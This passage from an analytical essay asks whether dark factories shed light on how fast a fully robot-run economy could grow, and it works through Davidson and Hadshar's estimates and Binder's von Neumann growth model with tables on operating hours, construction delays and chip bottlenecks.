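| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Governments paid for these expansions and guaranteed the demand. They also had car factories to convert, with buildings, power and many machine tools already in place. Workers who had assembled cars could learn to assemble tanks, whereas engineers would have had to reprogram and refit an automated car line. Synthetic rubber grew quickly in percentage terms because it started from almost nothing, but the industry took four years to build.

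Even a very large robot industry would probably not run short of operators. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run it. Scaling up RoboFab's planned staffing to that output would give nearly 800,000 workers, though a larger plant should need fewer people per robot.

A simple product may not need a new factory. Ukraine's makers of small attack drones began in workshops without purpose-built production lines and reached more than two million drones a year. A workshop can add benches and people within weeks if it can get motors, propellers and electronics. It will probably spend more on labour per drone than an automated plant would, but it can start delivering before the plant's machines arrive.

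## What dark factories show about a robot-built economy

Companies have often expanded quickly by hiring, whereas dark factories have not clearly expanded faster for having fewer workers. A sceptic could turn this record into an argument against forecasts of a robot-built economy:

1. Dark factories removed their operators.
2. If operators had limited how quickly companies build and expand factories, removing them would have sped this up.
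3. Dark factories show no clear speed-up.
4. Operators were therefore not the limit.
5. Removing all other human labour would make as little difference as removing operators did.
6. A fully automated economy would therefore grow little faster than today's.

Evidence from existing factories supports the first part of the argument reasonably well. The claim about all other human labour goes far beyond that evidence, because nobody has yet built a factory without that labour.

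### What the record can rule out

Most dark factories, including Xiaomi's phone plant and the Philips shaver plant, removed only some of their operators. In the clearest cases, FANUC's machining lines and sheet-metal plants, machines took over most of the work, and capacity then grew by only about 5% a year.

The lack of a speed-up is also hard to prove, because factories differ in country, product and demand. American chip plants took 43% longer to build than Taiwanese ones in the 2010s, Xiaomi's phone and car plants have little in common, and FANUC often had too few customers to justify expanding faster.

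Companies also rarely announce delays, which makes automated plants look quicker to build than they are. But a company that opened a dark factory in record time would probably advertise it, as Xiaomi did with its air-conditioner plant in Wuhan. Nobody seems to have credited a record construction time to the absence of operators, which is weak evidence that their absence does not speed up construction much.

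In the hypothetical gearbox plant, removing operators saved only two months out of 24. A saving that small would be impossible to detect by comparing a handful of plants in different countries and industries. But if dark factories typically opened in half the usual time, some sign of it should have appeared by now. So operators are probably not the main limit on how long a single project takes.

The need for people to run factories could still limit how many projects are worth starting. Denain and Rivière's estimates imply that a car plant with 2,000 builders needs 4,000 to 6,000 people to run it. If machines ran the plant, those people could form two or three more construction crews, and the country could build three or four factories at once. Construction dates for individual dark factories cannot show this effect, because each factory would take as long to build as before.

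Binder thinks an automated economy would grow faster mainly because it could reinvest more of its output. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there would be nobody to staff them. If companies could manufacture workers too, they could profitably reinvest far more.

### The people who stayed

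The main reply to the sceptic is that humans still did the building, installation and engineering, and still did the suppliers' work. In an economic model by Jones and Tonetti, total output depends heavily on "weak links", the tasks that improve most slowly. When they freeze the set of automated tasks, productivity growth falls sharply, even though the machines already in use keep improving. A dark factory that humans still have to build is in a similar position.

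The gearbox plant shows why automating one stage at a time can be misleading. The building takes nine months and the slowest machines take ten, and these periods overlap.

| Change to the 24-month project | Months saved |
|---|---|
| Halve construction time | 0 |
| Halve equipment lead time | 1 |
| Halve both | 5 |
| Halve both, and also commissioning and ramp-up | 10 |

Faster construction alone saves no time and faster machine deliveries alone save one month, but together they save five months. We can therefore infer little from the small effect of removing operators about what would happen if robots also put up buildings, made machines and connected them.

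Builders seem to be scarce. TSMC's shortage of skilled workers in Arizona is the clearest case here. The investment company BlackRock also warns, in a report covered in Axios' *BlackRock's new AI warning* (2026), that labour could constrain construction if the world cannot train workers quickly enough. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* puts the crew for a single data centre of 250,000 square feet at about 1,500 skilled tradespeople. Some projects already have permits, money and a grid connection but lack the workers to build them. If robots could do this work, construction might speed up, though no dark factory has yet tested this.

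Robots would not remove every delay, however. Concrete and furnace linings need time to cure, and a government may take as long to approve a robot-built plant as any other. Some jobs may also need humans for years. Binder argues that this matters less than it seems, because people whose jobs are automated can move into the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran out of workers. But people would have to retrain, and adding workers would have to speed up the remaining task. A thousand extra electricians could wire more factories at once, but they might not wire any one factory much faster.

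### Two quick estimates

No robot economy exists, so estimates of its speed come from calculation. Davidson and Hadshar give two rough estimates in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Both estimates assume today's machinery and plenty of AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

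Their first estimate compares the value of factories with what the factories produce. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints "bn", evidently a slip.) If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the time to replace the existing ones would be

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the doubling time to roughly a year or less. Two years may be too short, because human labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of production and complex factories often take more than a year to build. But autonomous factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The simple ratio also leaves out compounding. If new machines started work at once, doubling would take 0.69 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years, ignoring wear.

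The second estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too optimistic. A factory may last ten years, so the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the factory's cost. If the number of robots had to double in a year, the price of that year's robots would have to cover a whole new factory, which would raise that part of the cost tenfold. Builders would also have to finish factories in weeks, at great expense. These problems ease at a doubling time of around two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to one or two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because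 cheap AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's present cost. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

Unattended machining shops support the assumption that machines can work day and night, at least for some tasks. They provide no evidence that AI could manage a factory two to four times as well as people do, or that robots could build one in a few months.

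### A machine that makes machines

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes a much more detailed estimate in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in producing more capital.

Suppose an economy consists only of identical machines that make copies of themselves. Each machine makes 0.8 machines a year, and none wears out. If every new machine starts work immediately, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year. The doubling time is ln 2, or about 0.69, divided by the growth rate, which gives 0.87 years, or just over ten months.

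Now suppose each new machine takes some time to install. The machines that start work today were made by the smaller stock that existed before the delay. If *a* is the number of machines each one makes in a year and τ the delay in years, the growth rate *g* has to satisfy

g = a × e^(−gτ).

The table gives the solutions for two speeds. The second could represent the same machines running twice as many hours a week.

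| Installation delay | 0.8 machines a year | 1.6 machines a year | Gain from doubling the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.60 | 100% |
| Half a year | 0.59 | 0.98 | 65% |
| Two years | 0.38 | 0.54 | 44% |

With no delay, doubling operating hours doubles the growth rate. With a two-year delay, it raises the growth rate by less than half, because most machines are waiting to be installed instead of making more machines. Long delays therefore reduce the benefit of the longer operating hours that dark factories offer.

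The example also shows why longer hours matter more in a robot economy than at an ordinary company. A gearbox maker that runs longer hours gets a one-time increase in its rate of output. If a factory makes machines and its owner uses them all to make more machines, longer hours raise the growth rate for as long as this continues.

A real economy makes many goods that depend on one another. Steel mills need machines, and machine builders need steel. Binder's equation for this is

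x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *A* contains the materials and services each industry uses up, such as the steel in a car. *D* covers replacing worn-out equipment, and *B* contains the buildings and machines each industry needs per unit of yearly output. The von Neumann rate is the value of *g* at which industries, in a suitable mix, can all grow together with nothing left over. In the one-good example, *A* and *D* are zero and *B* is 1/0.8, so *g* is 0.8.

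Binder takes these quantities for 398 American industries from 2017 government tables, then adds two industries that supply robots and computing in place of workers. A robot costs $30,000 and replaces about four people because it works almost all the time. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1%.

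### Longer hours in Binder's model

Binder calculates the growth rate for four levels of plant use.

| Use of existing plants | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.56 | 14.9 months |
| Full use within existing shifts | 0.72 | 11.6 months |
| Emergency: day and night, with realistic stops | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| All 168 hours a week, no stops | 1.26 | 6.6 months |

Dark factories are most relevant to this table because they show how long machines can run unattended, but they may add less to the growth rate than it seems. Going from current to emergency use adds 0.23 to the rate, of which 0.16 comes from keeping machines busy during hours that companies already staff and only 0.07 from running them longer.

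Going from emergency use to 168 hours a week adds far more, but no plant can run that long because tools wear out and machines have to cool down. Even Mori Seiki's line at Iga probably averaged only about 113 hours a week. Part of the large gap between the two figures may come from how Binder obtained them. The emergency figure comes from a Census Bureau survey that asked manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, whereas the 168-hour figure comes from scaling up the hours that plants now work. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two.

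The upper figure also requires every industry to run continuously, including construction, which is listed at 40 hours a week in Binder's tables. FANUC's long unattended runs make continuous operation plausible for machining metal parts, but they are not evidence that robots can put up a building at night.

### Delays in Binder's model

The other important quantity is how long new buildings and machines wait before they produce anything. At emergency use and with no delay for equipment, Binder finds these rates:

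| Effective delay for structures | Construction time | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0.73 | 11.4 months |
| 6 months | 1 year | 0.68 | 12.2 months |
| 1 year | 2 years | 0.60 | 13.9 months |
| 2 years | 4 years | 0.49 | 17.0 months |

The effective delay is about half the construction time because builders use materials gradually. In a one-year project, they pour the concrete for the foundations nearly a year before the factory opens and install the last doors only a few days before. If builders add materials at a steady pace, the average delay is six months.

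A two-year construction delay slows growth less here than in the one-good example because structures make up only about half of the capital. New American factories commonly take two years to build. Cutting that to one year raises the growth rate from 0.60 to 0.68 and shortens the doubling time by less than two months. Binder uses Tesla's 168 days in Shanghai as an example of a six-month build. The plant took longer, but even a full year would lower the growth rate only from 0.73 to 0.68.

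Half the construction time is too short a delay for most plants, however, because it leaves out commissioning and ramp-up. In the gearbox plant, the building's materials sit unused for 4.5 months on average during construction, then for one month for the last machines and four for commissioning. If production rises steadily, the six-month ramp-up loses about as much output as three idle months, which brings the total delay to 12.5 months. For the machines, the delay after delivery is about seven months. Binder's closest combination, a year for structures and half a year for equipment, gives a growth rate of 0.54, or a doubling time of about 15 months.

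Removing the operators cuts this plant's ramp-up by two months, which shortens both delays by about one month. Judging by the neighbouring figures in Binder's table, the growth rate would rise by less than 0.02. Two more months of commissioning for the extra robots would more than cancel the gain. So dark factories are useful evidence about running hours but hardly affect the delays.

Binder also combines these effects with higher mining costs and a switch away from fossil fuels. With average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment, the economy doubles in 14 months at emergency use and in nine months at 168 hours a week. In an illustrative calculation where people consume part of the output, doubling takes 2.2 years and 1.2 years respectively. These calculations show what would be possible if robots could do every job. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast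 Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, wrote that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

### When automation slows growth

Automation can also lower the von Neumann growth rate. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder repeats the calculation with American data going back to 1947 and finds that the rate has more than halved since then. Companies replaced workers with more and better machines, which raised output per worker but also raised the amount of capital needed per unit of output. For an economy that has to build all its own machines, only the second effect matters. For example, Binder argues that if robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers is a better model to copy than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery.

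Dark factories could have the same problem. Suppose the robots, sensors and storage for unattended running add 30% to the cost of a plant's equipment. If the plant used to run 80 hours a week and can now run all 168, it runs 2.1 times as long and needs 1.3/2.1, or about 0.62, times as much capital per product. If it already ran three shifts, it needs 1.3 times as much. Most of the flexible manufacturing systems for which Tchijov and Sheinin had data on hours ran three shifts.

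Some automated plants, such as Mori Seiki's, needed fewer machines as well as fewer workers, though each machine presumably cost more. But a fast-growing robot economy might look quite different from a dark factory, with cheap general-purpose robots operating simple machines in place of people. Tesla similarly used a simple production line in a tent to add output at Fremont.

Removing people saves capital elsewhere. When Binder takes out buildings and services that exist only for human workers, the growth rate rises from 0.68 to 0.88, which shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to nine and a half. Most of the saving comes from offices and the business services used to manage staff. Binder assumes a saving of only 10% on production buildings with washrooms, locker rooms and car parks. This is another reason to expect little gain from removing workers from the factory floor if the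 rest of the company still employs people.

### The first doubling

Today's economy could not start growing at the von Neumann rate, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take in the United States. Binder imagines a planner who directs investment in 71 industries to make the economy grow as fast as possible while keeping consumption at its present level. The best measure of progress is the output of utilities, mostly electricity, because every other industry needs energy.

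| Energy output | Years at current use | Years at emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These figures assume that new plants start work immediately. With realistic delays, the first doubling at emergency use takes about four years instead of 2.4. Energy expands more slowly than machinery or metals because power stations need a lot of capital and the energy industry is already large. Machinery output can double within months because it starts from a very small share of the economy.

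Later doublings come faster. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3 years. By then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix.

Running plants for longer and closer to capacity shortens the first doubling by nearly two years, slightly more than the delays add. Experience from dark factories could help most here. Power stations already run for most of the week, so much of the gain probably comes from the factories that make their equipment, and many of those depend on machining. A machine shop can start running overnight much sooner than anyone could build a second one.

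The timeline starts only when robots can do every job, and Binder adds that investors may take a while to change course. A single planner is also better coordinated than thousands of companies. Binder's simpler calculation assumes that investors put a fixed share of national output into an autonomous sector. Total output doubles in around five years if that share is 13%, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about 12 years if it is 0.1%. Growth compounds so quickly in the model that even very small investments eventually become large.

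### Chips and other slow industries

The most common technical objection is that some industries cannot expand this fast. Computer chips are the usual example, since every robot needs them. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* concedes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do, could make engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster. But without humanoid robots, chipmakers would still have to wait 12 to 18 months for ASML's lithography machines, whose specialised parts come from suppliers with limits of their own.

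Binder, commenting online as djbinder, replies that chips account for only a small part of the capital a robot economy needs, and that companies could make up for long delays by starting more chip plants earlier. For example, if a chip plant takes three years to build, its materials are tied up for an average of a year and a half before it opens. In an economy that doubles every year, that delay multiplies the materials' drag on growth by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If chip plants made up 2% of all capital, they would tie up resources equivalent to nearly 6%, which would slow growth somewhat but not stop it.

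The reply works better for an economy that has been growing quickly for years than for the first doubling, when nobody has built the extra plants in advance. Binder also acknowledges that the tables could hide a chip shortage inside a larger industry, and had not yet examined the question in detail when making the comment. The tables could hide a shortage of robot parts in the same way. In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year, yet today's output of precision reducers would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year. Average figures for the machinery industry would not show that limit.

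In the third part of the series, which covers slow industries more generally, Binder gives each industry its own construction time and adds start-up delays for 19 of them, including metals, chemicals, chips and electric power. This hardly changes the growth rate, which is 0.68, compared with 0.66 in the simpler model with delays of half a year for structures and about five weeks for equipment.

That result depends on how quickly Binder expects robots to work. The calculation removes all time for permits, matches construction to the fastest recent projects and cuts start-up delays to about a third. Chip plants did not generally become quicker to build between 1990 and 2020, even as the plants themselves became more automated, but people were still building them. Binder also counts only the time it takes to make a machine, not the wait in the queue for it. A large power transformer takes about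 three months to make, but customers may wait years for one. In steady growth, suppliers would have expanded enough to avoid such queues, but a robot-run power company would still face them during the first doubling.
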